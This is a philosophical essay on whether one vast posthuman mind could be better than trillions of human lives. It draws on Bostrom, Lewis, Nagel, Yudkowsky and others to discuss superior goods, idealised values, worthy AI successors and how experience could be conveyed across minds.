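One unit of the first good is better than any amount of the third, whose total value never exceeds 4. Yet three units of the second good (5.25) are better than one of the first, and three of the third (3.5) are better than one of the second. Strong superiority therefore holds between the first and third goods but not between neighbours. Weak superiority does hold between neighbours, since two units of the first good, for example, are better than any amount of the second. None of the goods is infinitely valuable, and the numbers in each row are fairly close to those in the next.

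The problem is that later units count for almost nothing. If we treated human lives like this, the hundredth happy life in Future A would add less than a billionth of a billionth of what the first one added, and A has 10^16 lives. A gentler decline would only postpone the problem. It is hard to believe that someone's happiness adds almost nothing to the world because so many other people are happy.

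Another response fits vast minds better. Knutsson (2016) describes the philosopher Erik Carlson's proposal that a very good life must contain most of the goods on a list that includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. More pleasure can always make a life with only pleasure slightly better, but it can't make that life very good. Adding a new type of good is arguably never a tiny improvement. If so, any sequence from human goods to a truly new one must include at least one large step, and the sequence of tiny steps described above could not exist.

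But a new good might begin faintly. We could instead describe the sequence by physical changes, turning a human brain into a vast mind one small part at a time. Knutsson considers restating the argument in terms of small factual steps, though he doubts that this would save it. Someone who believes in the superior good would then have to say either that a single part can make an enormous difference or that the boundary is vague. Knutsson attributes a view like the second to Mozaffar Qizilbash. On such a view, serious illness might be worse than any amount of non-serious illness, even though no illness is worse than any amount of a slightly milder one, because it is vague which illnesses are serious. Vagueness makes superior goods easier to defend, but it gives us no reason to think that a vast mind would have one.

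### Reasons to doubt that there are new kinds of value

A simple hedonist can say that only pleasure is good in itself, so a vast mind could have stranger, longer or more intense pleasures but no new kind of value. The value of a planet-sized mind's experiences could then be measured on the same scale as the pleasure of a warm bath. This view implies that an oyster's life of faint pleasure would be better than a rich human life if it lasted long enough, a conclusion the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* accepts.

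Mill's hedonism is more complicated, because he thought that the nature of a pleasure, such as its nobility, can make it more valuable, but that nobility without enjoyment is worth nothing. Crisp asks why, if nobility can make a pleasure better, it can't also be good in its own right. A hedonist who allows that some quality unknown to us could make a vast mind's pleasures better has already admitted that something we lack can affect value, and faces the same question about that quality.

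Desire-fulfilment theories allow for new things to want, perhaps ones no human could understand, but getting them would be good for the same reason it is good for a child to get the bicycle she wanted. Objective list theories are the most open to new kinds of value, because a list can always be missing something. But it is also hard to test whether such kinds exist under these theories, because if there is no rule for what belongs on the list, nobody can show whether it is complete.

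The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different worry, about his own optimism. He thinks the best futures could be vastly better than anything we know, because small changes in brain chemistry already make a dramatic difference to the quality of human experience, and much larger changes are physically possible. His best guess about how he could be wrong is that human values are small: even if the space of possible minds is as large as he thinks, humans may be unable to value anything very different in depth or intensity from what they have now. Carlsmith also expects that someone who really understood a very good future would recognise in it what had once moved them about love, joy or beauty. This expectation fits better with a future containing far more of our own goods than with one containing goods of a completely new kind.

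Suppose his worry is right, and someone who came to know a vast mind's strangest experiences perfectly still didn't care about them. The philosopher David Lewis bases a person's values on what they would want to want if they knew the options. On theories like Lewis's, those experiences wouldn't be a value for that person. If human values are limited in this way, we would have fewer reasons to want a future full of such minds, but the experiences could still be good for the minds that had them.

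### Handling a value nobody can describe

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that if knowledge grows, we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* uses this point against longtermists who rank possible futures, because their rankings make big assumptions about what people will come to value. The objection is fair, but leaving unknown values out is also an assumption, since it treats them as if they added up to zero. Anyone who ranks futures has to assume something about unknown values and should at least state that assumption.

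Suppose that k is 1, so that A and B are equally good as far as we know. An unknown good of size G, with probability p, and an unknown harm of size H, with probability q, change B's expected value by

pG − qH.

If the probabilities and sizes are equal, the change is zero. If both sizes are 10^20 and someone sets p at 2% and q at 1%, B's expected value rises by 10^18, a hundred times everything in A, so a made-up difference of one percentage point decides the comparison. If someone treats the unknown good as infinitely valuable, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every known good, unless an equally small chance of an infinite harm offsets it.

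It is better to leave an unknown value out of the total and to say so, for example with "B is as good as A, counting only the goods we know about." The value should affect the ranking only if there is some evidence about which minds would have it and whether it would be good or bad.

We can have evidence that a state is valuable without being able to describe it fully. Someone deaf from birth can learn that music is valuable from how much time people spend on it and what they give up for it. If many minds had enjoyed human pleasures and later gave them up for some other state, with no sign that they were addicted to it or built to approve of it, that would be a reason to give the state some weight. Unknown goods may also be more likely than unknown harms if minds can redesign themselves, because they would tend to keep states they found good and remove those they found bad. This reason is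 weaker if the minds' designers cared more about their usefulness than their welfare, or if a mind could no longer undo a change that had gone wrong.

Without evidence of this kind, the possibility of new values mostly makes the value of B more uncertain. The minds in A are human-like, so they are less likely to have the unknown goods or the unknown harms. But they might be better at discovering new values. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says he likes open-ended futures and worries about any perfected future in which everyone has to do the same thing. If the people in A were free to change themselves, 10^16 of them could try very different ways of living, while the single mind in B might pursue the same aims for a billion years.

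## Choosing whose standards to judge by

Suppose the single mind in Future B does pursue the same aims for a billion years. It is conscious and never in pain. It spends nearly all its time on one activity that no human could understand, and values that activity above all else. It has never had a friend or heard a joke. These facts alone don't settle whether the mind's life was good, because that also depends on the standard used to judge it.

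They could use our present values. Most people today care about friendship, humour and variety, so they would probably give Future B some credit for its contentment but still prefer the 10^16 people in Future A. But present values have a poor record as a guide to later worlds. A European judge in 1700 might have judged our century harshly for its lack of piety and disrespect for kings, and might have changed his mind after living in it for a year.

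That suggests using idealised values, which are what we would want if we were fully informed, acquainted with the options and thinking clearly. By this standard, B is good if we would come to care about its strange activity once we knew it well, though nobody can say in advance whether we would.

If we let inhabitants judge their own worlds, we may have no way to rank A and B, since the vast mind in B thinks its life is superb and the people in A may be just as pleased with theirs. Letting the mind in B judge both worlds is no better, because its designers could have made it approve of its own life. Another vast mind might also despise everything it does, as Stapledon's mad worlds and their opponents despised each other.

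Finally, some things may be good or bad whatever any mind thinks of them. B could then be worthless even if its mind and every well-informed human admired it. The vast mind's opinion would be evidence of B's value but wouldn't create it, much as a mathematician's opinion doesn't make a theorem true. But we trust mathematicians partly because other people can check their proofs, and nobody has checked a vast mind's moral judgments.

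### Lewis's theory and Bostrom's use of it

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, develops a version of the idealised standard. He starts by roughly defining a value as a thing of the right kind that we would tend to value in ideal conditions, which leaves five questions to answer.

Lewis defines valuing something as wanting to want it. A smoker may crave a cigarette but wish he didn't, in which case he wants it without valuing it. A woman who finds opera dull but wishes she loved it values opera, even though she has no desire to hear any.

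Anything a person can want can be a value, including states of the world, such as peace, and personal qualities, such as bravery.

Conditions are ideal when you are perfectly acquainted with the thing. In his statement of the theory, Bostrom adds that you must also be thinking about it as clearly as possible. Reading that parenthood is tiring and wonderful doesn't make you acquainted with it, because you would need to know in detail what it is like.

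People might not all want the same things under ideal conditions, so it matters who "we" are. Bostrom avoids the problem by defining what is a value "for you". Elsewhere he speaks more freely of what we want, and Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that the "we" in Bostrom's work often describes educated, wealthy people in rich countries. Vaccari cites the observation that cultures shaped by Buddhism and Confucianism tend not to share the Western values in transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits. Idealised human values may therefore be several sets of values that lead to different judgements of B.

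The last question is whether cruelty would have been good if humans had been disposed to love it. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

The theory is subjective, since it explains value in terms of our attitudes. It still allows people to be wrong about what is valuable, because they can be wrong about what they would want to want if they knew it better. Bostrom's argument depends on this. We lack the faculties to become acquainted with some posthuman experiences, so we can't tell by introspection whether we would want to want them. But we may still be disposed to want to want them if we knew them better, in which case they are already values for us.

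Vaccari illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Someone who likes music may not understand or enjoy Bach's *Mass in B Minor*, but it may still be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he knew it. The activity that fills the life of B's mind could be among the values of all of us in the same way. Bostrom concludes that people can explore posthuman life without giving up their present values, and that one way to favour human beings is to help them realise ideals that lie beyond human biology.

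The argument shows only that posthuman goods may be values for us, and the same reasoning allows that they would bore or disgust us. Agar also objects that Bostrom's version of the theory could take values away as well as add them. Posthumans with a very keen sense of smell might take fine pleasure in the scent of dog excrement, but it is hard to believe that this pleasure is one of our values now, or that parents have a reason to engineer children who would enjoy the smell.

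### Whether the improved judge still speaks for you

Suppose a retired bus driver has never cared for mathematics or much else that might resemble what B does. To find out what she would want under ideal conditions, we could imagine engineers giving her the faculties she needs to appreciate B's activity. If this took only a millionth of B's hardware, she would have to grow to 10^10 brain-equivalents, and her original brain would be one ten-billionth of the mind judging B. If that mind finds B glorious, it is unclear why the driver should care.

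Murphy (1999) describes two objections to judging by what our idealised selves would want. David Sobel argues that the limitations idealisation removes are fundamental in shaping our capacity to value as we do. Choosing one career or one spouse means something partly because a human life is too short for many of either, and a mind with endless time might not see the point of such choices. Connie Rosati argues that what our idealised selves want may lack authority over us.

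Michael Smith's rival theory deals with part of the problem. According to Smith (2009), to judge something desirable in certain circumstances is to believe that, if you were fully rational, you would want it to happen in those circumstances. Being fully rational means being open to no rational criticism. This separates the mind that judges from the circumstances it judges. The driver's enlarged self may adore difficult mathematics and still want the driver, as she actually is, to spend the afternoon fishing. So the driver's limits can still count in judging how her own life should go, but they count for less in judging Future B, because she isn't in it.

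Bostrom thinks that people can survive large changes, especially ones that add capacities. An education can transform someone's intellectual life without replacing the person, and he expects the same of extra memory or sensitivity if most of the person's important memories, activities and feelings remain. He also suggests exploring the posthuman realm in small steps. The person could then object at each stage, although a long series of changes she accepted could still end with a mind she would have hated at the start.

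It helps to distinguish changes that let a person find out whether she likes something from changes that simply make her like it. Learning Russian would let her find out whether she likes Pushkin, but she would learn nothing about his poems from a pill that made her love them unread. This distinction is harder to apply to new faculties because they may bring new tastes with them, as a dog's keen sense of smell comes with an interest in other dogs' scent marks.

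One could test for this by varying the route. Suppose one copy of the driver acquires new musical faculties before mathematical ones and ends up admiring B, while another acquires them in the opposite order and finds B empty. There would then be no single answer to what the driver would want. If a thousand different routes led to admiration, even when the engineers had tried not to build in a taste for B, we would have much better reason to regard the verdict as her own.

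Joe Carlsmith's claim that we would recognise a very good future, if we really understood it, suggests another test. The enlarged driver should be able to see in B something that moved the old driver, perhaps the beauty of a clear winter morning on an empty road. She might not be able to explain this to her old self. Similarly, a four-year-old can't see what her parents get out of marriage, but at forty she may realise that it contains some of what she loved about being carried home asleep. This test would rule out many cases of engineered liking, because a pill can produce delight with no connection to what someone cared about before.

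It is less certain that we would recognise something we care about in every good future, even if we fully understood it. We would if a future is good only when it fulfils our idealised values. But if things can be good independently of us, perhaps no human would recognise the best of them, however much she understood.

### Values that belong to humans

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar himself argues that some value is relative to a species, so members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Humans may therefore have good reason to refuse radical enhancement, even if posthumans would have good reason to be glad of their lives. On this view, B in our example could be excellent for its mind yet give humans no reason to prefer it to A, and the two judgments would not conflict.

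It is odd for shared values to depend on species membership. Biologists usually separate species by which animals can breed with one another, and whether someone can have children with a human has little to do with whether she can love a song. If an alien wept at Schubert for the same reasons people do, it would share a human value without being human. Agar's argument is more convincing if it concerns minds with a similar psychology. The people in A would then share many of our values, but the boundary would be gradual, and a vast mind that had grown out of a human one might fall partly inside it.

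In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defends a human point of view. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it, and people who care specially about human beings aren't making a mistake about our importance to the universe. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to understand us well and conclude that it would be best to remove us. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the right question to ask any humans who accept the aliens' reasoning.

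Peter Singer replied that people often ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. Loyalty can also be a reason to take a side, but an evaluator has to judge which outcome is better. A father in a shipwreck can save his own daughter first and still admit that the other children's lives are worth just as much. Humans could likewise be right to resist Williams's aliens without having shown that a world run by aliens would be worse.

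Williams's argument is stronger against those who hope to judge vast minds from no point of view at all. Humans have to start from things that humans can care about. This needn't make them selfish, since people already care about whales and old forests, and a human point of view could include admiration for a mind very unlike ours. If B came about without harming anybody, there would be no sides to choose between.

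### Three critics of Bostrom

Vaccari thinks Bostrom asks us to treat an unknown as a reason, and quotes Agar's remark that Bostrom resembles a home buyer "prepared to purchase sight unseen". Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it that she understands beforehand, such as that she likes flying, enjoys risks and has heard that it is safe. Vaccari says we have no comparable reasons in the case of posthuman values.

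Bostrom could answer that he is proposing to explore these possibilities before we commit to them, as a buyer views a house. The chance of finding something precious is a reason to look, and we can understand this reason without understanding what we might find. People fund expeditions and drill wells on similar grounds. This answer works for changes that people can try and then reverse, but not for someone who can learn what being a planet-sized mind is like only by becoming one permanently.

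Vaccari also complains that Bostrom's picture gives us no way to rank posthuman changes. Becoming posthuman could mean having gills, or wings, or eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum, and the picture gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. Perhaps different creatures live in different worlds of experience, none wider or better than the rest. Vaccari is right that a description of possible minds doesn't show which ones we should aim to become. But Bostrom claims only that some posthuman modes of being would be very good, and says that others would be wretched. We can also reject many possible minds without being able to rank them all. If one mind spends its life in terror and another in peaceful curiosity, it is hard to believe that neither has the better life merely because they perceive different worlds.

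Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, argues that we can't assume values stay fixed across cultures or centuries. A memory we call enhanced today might be normal among posthumans, who might consider a normal human memory a disability. Technology can change the standards too. Someone who gets an implant to store extra information may come to think of memory as storage and retrieval, and judge every later improvement by speed and capacity. She might then consider it progress to be able to recite every conversation with her late husband, even if she no longer felt anything when she did.

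This is a good reason to distrust predictions of what posthumans will value, but a weaker objection to evaluating their world, since we can judge it by a standard its inhabitants don't share. If a future society came to admire slavery, we could still say it had become worse.

Porter also argues that some values conflict by their nature, so nobody can maximize all of them. He uses a story by Ted Chiang in which people can take a drug that stops them seeing beauty in faces. At a school that requires it, children with burns and facial abnormalities no longer face rejection, but the students gain this equality by giving up the experience of facial beauty. Porter thinks no technology could avoid this choice by making everyone equally beautiful, because beauty depends on contrast with something plainer.

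That example is open to doubt, since a person could walk through a gallery of equally fine paintings and find each one beautiful, perhaps with the memory of worse ones for contrast. But even if Porter is right, one world can be better than another without having the most of everything. Bostrom's claim that some posthuman lives would be very good can be true even if those lives involve sacrifices. The conflict also affects our two futures differently, because the people in A would have to trade equality against other goods, while B contains only one person and so cannot have inequality.

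The bioethicist Søren Holm has raised the question of whether we can compare human and posthuman lives at all. Bostrom accepts that some pairs of possible lives may be too different to compare, and assumes only that in some pairs one life is definitely better. That assumption is enough for his thesis that some posthuman lives would be very good, but not for ranking A against B, because a human life and the life of a planet-sized mind may be too different to compare. Even then, we could still say that a B in unrelieved agony was worse than A.

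### Fragile value and worthy successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that most possible minds would create almost nothing of worth. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a good future has to be shaped by minds that inherit human values in detail. He imagines that a mind with nearly all our values but no boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value everything we value except subjective experience, and build a magnificent civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

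The claim depends on how the ingredients of value combine. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and that a future has nine of them in full and none of the tenth. Its value is 0.9 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Consciousness looks like an ingredient that multiplies, at least for those who think welfare requires experience, while humour looks more like one that adds. Boredom is disputed, because a simple hedonist would see nothing wrong with an endless replay of bliss.

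Yudkowsky expects human values themselves to favour growth and change, and he doesn't require the future to look human. But he argues that a change has to be an improvement by some criterion, and that human minds are the only place he knows to find the criterion we care about. He therefore judges vast minds by idealised human values, and rejects the hope that a mind with arbitrary goals will make something beautiful just because it is clever.

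Others are more willing to hand over the future. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec calls future machines our "mind children" and thinks humanity should give them every advantage, then bow out when it has nothing more to contribute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his talk *AI Succession* (2023) that people should prepare for succession by AI and welcome it. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the long-term future of AI, uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants such a successor to be conscious and to keep expanding what life can do.

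The success of human parents is little evidence that a mind built from scratch will turn out well. Moravec's comparison of such minds to children makes succession sound familiar, and parents do accept that their children will live by different values. But a child inherits a human brain and grows up among people, so she will almost certainly feel pain and get bored, whatever her parents teach her. A mind built from scratch has only what its makers or its training put there.

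Faggella and Yudkowsky would both regard an unconscious successor as a disaster, and neither thinks that intelligence alone would make one worthy. They disagree partly about how many of our values a mind needs for its future to be worth having. Consciousness and open-ended growth may be enough for Faggella, while Yudkowsky fears that a mind with only those could still leave out most of what matters. The mind in B, which is conscious and content and does one thing for a billion years, would fail by both standards unless its single activity has more variety than we can see.

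The two sides also differ over whose approval counts. Someone who thinks a greater mind has a greater claim to set the direction of life might accept a future that no human would approve of, even after getting to know it fully. Yudkowsky would conclude from that lack of approval that something had gone badly wrong. More facts about the successor's abilities wouldn't settle this part of the dispute, because the two sides could agree on all of them.

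Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that if a small difference in values is enough to make a future nearly worthless, as the fragility argument claims, the differences between humans may be enough too. Two people who each became fully informed might want very different futures, and each might find the other's nearly worthless. Anyone who trusts other humans to shape the future well has to believe either that our idealised values are unusually similar or that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. If value is less fragile, some non-human minds may also shape the future well enough.

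### Adding minds and replacing people

Someone can think the mind in B would be a magnificent successor and still object to killing anyone to make room for it. Bostrom, for example, favours posthuman lives but would resist painlessly replacing six billion people with six billion similar ones, because the deaths would be involuntary and human beings "are not disposable".

The objection has almost no weight if we judge only by total welfare. If k is 1, the mind in B has a welfare of 10^16, counting an ordinary human life as 1. Killing all of the roughly 8 × 10^9 people alive today would lower the total by less than a millionth, and an equally small improvement to B's welfare would make up for it. Anyone who finds the killing clearly wrong must be relying on something besides the total, such as people's rights or their lack of consent.

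Whether B replaces people may depend on where it is built. If it collected its power by shading Earth, it would need all our sunlight, and everyone here would freeze. If its collectors orbited elsewhere, it would use a tiny share of the Sun's output without affecting people. The mind and its welfare could be the same in both cases, so thinking highly of B's life is no reason to choose the version that kills us.

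Bostrom would prefer another possibility to both of these, in which as many existing people as possible get the chance to become posthuman and benefit from it themselves. He thinks merely adding posthumans to the existing population would be worse. Future A suits this aim better than Future B, because billions of people could not continue as separate persons within a single mind.

Humanity could also end without any killing. Suppose people lived long and happy lives beside the mind in B, freely chose to have no children, and died of old age. Bostrom's objection to the swap wouldn't apply, since nobody would have died to make room for anybody. Someone who shares Williams's attachment to human beings might still think a great deal had been lost, while Moravec would probably call it a graceful exit. Over a billion years, this disagreement may be more relevant than Bostrom's objection, because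 everyone alive today will be dead long before then.

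## Finding out how much of their experience could be conveyed to us

Idealised human values can settle whether Future B is good only if somebody comes to know the activity that fills the life of the mind in B. That mind might be able to tell us about it. A message might convey that the experience is good, how good it is, or what it is like, and could succeed at one of these but fail at another.

Someone deaf from birth can learn from other people's devotion to music that it is valuable, but no amount of conversation would teach her what it sounds like.

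*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) imagines a much larger gap of the same kind. Its fictional writer is a possible future self of the reader, with a vastly expanded mind. The writer promises that life in Utopia is wonderful, but explains that "happy" and "delight" describe human experience and fall far short. The writer says the best moment of the reader's life is no closer to this life than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Someone who believed the letter would learn that such a life is very good, but almost nothing about what it is like.

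It is harder to convey how good an experience is, because the sender and the receiver need a shared unit. Choices alone can't put two minds on the same scale, but a single mind that has known both a human pleasure and some new state can compare them:

R = (u(new) − u(neutral)) / (u(human) − u(neutral))

Here u is the mind's utility function, and rescaling u leaves R unchanged. Suppose the mind is indifferent between a guaranteed hour of the best human pleasure and a gamble that gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of an hour of the new state and otherwise a neutral hour. Then R is 1,000. R measures the mind's preferences, so it may not match how much better one hour feels than the other. Like Mill's judges, the mind must have experienced both, so the method fails if it has never had a human pleasure.

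### Why description may not be enough

Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) gives the classic argument that we can't learn what it is like to be a very different creature. Most bats find their way by sonar, shrieking and listening for the echoes. Imagining that you have webbed arms and poor eyesight and spend the day upside down in an attic tells you only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. You can draw only on your own experience when you imagine, and Nagel thinks you can't turn that experience into a bat's by adding to it, taking parts away, or both.

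Nagel still allows us a "schematic conception" of the bat's experience. We can work out from its body and behaviour that it perceives objects in three dimensions and feels some version of pain, fear and hunger. That is enough to judge a lot about its life. If we know that a trapped bat is terrified, we know that something bad is happening to it, even if we don't know how bat terror feels. But Nagel also expects that we couldn't describe some conscious life elsewhere in the universe even in our most general terms. If nothing in B resembles enjoyment or fear, its mind may have trouble telling us even whether its life is good.

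An experience can be precise and real even if we can't imagine it. Nagel points out that Martians might be unable to form any detailed idea of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, and we know this because we are human.

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white laboratory and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. In the version in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, she then sees a red tomato. She seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that physical science leaves out some facts about experience, although he later changed his mind.

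Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, agrees that lessons wouldn't have helped Mary but denies that she was missing a fact. He argues that someone who first tastes Vegemite, a yeast spread, gains abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, also counts remembering the experience among these abilities. The 1983 postscript compares us to a machine that stores and reasons about information and also makes a template of each pattern it meets. There is no reason to expect that the machine could make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, not information.

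On Jackson's original view, a complete physical description of the mind in B would leave out facts about its experience, perhaps including the ones that make its life good. But on Lewis's view, the description need not leave out any facts, even though nobody who read it could imagine being that mind. A reader might then be able to work out that the mind's life was going well, much as an engineer works out that a bridge will stand, but she would still need a theory of welfare to tell her which facts to look for.

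The philosopher L. A. Paul is more pessimistic. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like before having it, and her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that prospective parents can't assign this experience a value "with any degree of accuracy at all" because they don't know what it will be like. If that is true of parenthood, which billions of people have experienced, we have little hope of estimating how good it is to be a planet-sized mind.

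### Learning part of what an experience is like

People read books to learn about experiences they haven't had. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, mentions one by Karl Marlantes, who fought in a war and wrote about it partly for politicians deciding whether to send young people to fight. Cath grades knowledge of what an experience is like. Someone who has been to war has gold-standard knowledge of how it feels, someone who knows it partly through similar experiences of her own has silver, and someone who knows only facts about it has bronze.

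Cath explains silver with an example from Kendall Walton. Emily imagines her friend Oscar exploring a cave, starts to feel panicky herself, and thinks that Oscar feels like this, using her own panic as a sample of his. An ambulance officer who had faced badly injured and sometimes violent people could do the same when reading about war, if she learned from the book which of her experiences were similar to those it described, and in what respects.

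This gives Cath a reply to Paul, whose argument depends on the claims that you can know what having a child is like only if you have had one, and that you can estimate its value only if you know what it is like. If "know" means gold-standard knowledge, the first claim is trivially true but the second is doubtful. A woman who brought up two younger brothers may have a fair idea of what it is worth to her to have a small child fall asleep on her shoulder. She could still be wrong about how she would feel about a child of her own, but that is a reason to widen her estimate rather than abandon it.

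Lewis never tasted Vegemite, but according to *Knowing what it's like* (2023), he still had some knowledge of what it was like, because such knowledge can be more or less exact. For instance, he had presumably eaten other salty food.

Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, argues that skilled imaginers can use "imaginative scaffolding" to work out what some experiences are like, sometimes even when these are radically different from any they have had. Someone who has never lived in a submarine might start with a windowless office, add the hum of a ship's engine and the smell of a crowded dormitory, and then imagine this lasting three months instead of an afternoon. She might be wrong about the result, but she would probably come closer than someone who knew only basic facts about the submarine.

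Scaffolding can only build on experiences we have already had. Mary could not get red by combining all the greys she has ever seen. So the silver standard seems within reach for Future A, where the minds are human-like, and for whatever B's mind has in common with ours. If its activity includes something like the relief of finally seeing how a proof works, a mathematician could use her own relief as a sample. For anything in B's mind that has no counterpart in ours, we could meet only the bronze standard.

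### What a sentence can express but a brain cannot hold

Some experiences might be beyond us even if the mind in B could put them into words. Bostrom says we may lack the brainpower to grasp them, just as we can't visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere or read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall and understanding. We needn't suppose, he says, that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence of ours could express.

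The sphere is easy to express. It consists of all the points that satisfy

x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₀₀² = r².

We can prove things about high-dimensional shapes that we can't picture. In an ordinary three-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 1 − 0.99³ of the volume, or about 3%. In 200 dimensions, it contains 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A schoolchild can check this on a calculator. We might likewise be able to check each step of an argument about a vast mind's welfare without being able to imagine that mind's life.

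New words help if the problem is our language. A wine taster's vocabulary can teach a beginner to notice flavours she had been missing. But no vocabulary would let her keep a million flavours in mind at once, which the mind in B might do all the time.

Describing their experience to us could also take too long. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second on average. At that rate, someone who listened for 16 hours a day for 80 years would take in about 7 × 10^10 bits. Even if describing the state of B's mind at one moment took just one bit for each of its 10^16 brain-equivalents, which is surely far too few, hearing the description would take about 150,000 such lifetimes. A summary could be much shorter, especially if the state was repetitive, and saying only that the state was good would take a second.

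### Describing structure and drawing analogies

Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience to beings who can't have it. He thinks it could explain some of the structure of seeing to a person blind from birth, though not everything about what seeing is like. Language already conveys some of this structure. Gloria Marmor (1978) asked people who had been blind from an early age to judge how similar various colours are. Their answers produced roughly the same colour wheel as sighted people's, with orange between red and yellow.

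The mind in B could send us a similar map of its states, marking which ones it seeks and which it avoids. That would be evidence about which are good. The map would be less useful if the mind sought states it didn't enjoy, as addicts do. If the map gave only the distances between states, and not what the mind did in them, a world of bliss and a world of agony might have the same map.

Experiments on people who gain sight late show how little of one sense can carry over to another at first. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues (2011) tested five patients in India, aged 8 to 17 and blind since birth, within two days of operations that gave them useful sight. When the patients saw a shape like a toy building block, they could pick it out again by sight 92% of the time. When they felt a shape and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, little better than guessing,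 even though they had known such shapes by touch all their lives. Those whom the team could retest improved markedly within days, so what they knew by touch did help once they had some experience of seeing.

Analogies across the senses are less informative than maps. Nagel says that "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" is of little use, as anyone who has both heard a trumpet and seen red can tell. A person born blind can't tell, because she has only heard the trumpet. We would be in her position if the mind in B compared its activity to swimming in cold water. The comparison might be very apt or nearly worthless, and we couldn't find out which without experiencing the activity. It would help if the mind said which feature of the swim it meant, such as the shock at the start or the calm afterwards.

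### Extrapolating from the best human moments

Carlsmith recommends starting from our own lives. He thinks peak experiences show that life can be at least as good as it was in those moments, and that we can then imagine going much further in the same direction. Bostrom uses the same method in the letter, whose writer asks the reader to recall a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in prayer or in conversation on a terrace at night, and then says that even this was only a spark.

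This method keeps the message connected to things people already care about, which matters because, as Carlsmith notes, a utopia can lose all its appeal if the only thing we know about it is that we can't comprehend it. But it's unclear in which direction to extrapolate. If one person's best moment was a quiet morning with a newborn baby and another's was winning a championship, extrapolating from each may lead to very different places. The letter's writer also insists that life in utopia is not just more of what the reader has, which is a reason to doubt that any simple extrapolation would reach it.

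People also forget their starting points. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, and later asked them to rate the total pain. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but length made almost no difference to the later ratings, which mostly reflected the pain at its worst moment and in the last few minutes. The patients therefore remembered something of the peak, which is the part an extrapolation needs.

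People can predict an experience poorly even when they have had it before. For a study published in 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about pain relief at several points around childbirth. A month beforehand and in early labour, they tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. During active labour, they cared more about avoiding pain, and a month after the birth their preference had moved back. Women who had given birth before showed the same pattern. The sample is small, and both studies concern pain rather than joy. But if a woman has trouble giving due weight to a pain she felt a month ago, she will probably have more trouble with a pleasure a thousand times stronger than any she has felt.

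### Intermediate beings and interfaces

A message could also reach us through a series of progressively smaller minds. If each mind had twice the hardware of the next one down, it would take about 53 doublings to get from a human brain to the mind in B. Each mind would explain itself to the next one down, which might understand it well enough to pass something on.

Much would get lost on the way. Suppose each mind could convey 90% of what it was told about the experience. After 53 steps, about 0.4% would remain:

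0.9^53 ≈ 0.004

A simple verdict of "good" or "bad" would survive better. If each step reversed it by mistake with probability e, the chance of receiving the right verdict after n steps would be

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2.

With e at 1%, the chance is 67% after 53 steps. If three minds at every step each passed on the verdict and the next ones went with the majority, the chance would rise to about 98%. This works only if the three minds make mistakes independently. If one designer built all three to admire larger minds, their three reports could be no more reliable than one.

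People who have had experiences they can't put into words are the nearest thing we have to such messengers. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2006) gave psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, to 36 volunteers who had never taken hallucinogens. The researchers used questionnaires that count being hard to put into words as one mark of a mystical experience, and 22 volunteers met their criteria for a complete one. Two months later, 67% of the volunteers rated the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. Some compared it to the birth of a first child or the death of a parent.

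Someone who has never taken psilocybin can learn from these figures that the experience mattered to most of the volunteers, and roughly how much, but still have very little idea what it was like. The figures are weaker evidence that the experience was good, since nearly a third of the volunteers reported strong or extreme fear at some point in the session. A drug might also produce a feeling of importance directly, just as déjà vu makes something feel familiar when there is no memory of it. Similarly, a vast mind might rate its own activity as supremely meaningful only because something produced that feeling in it directly.

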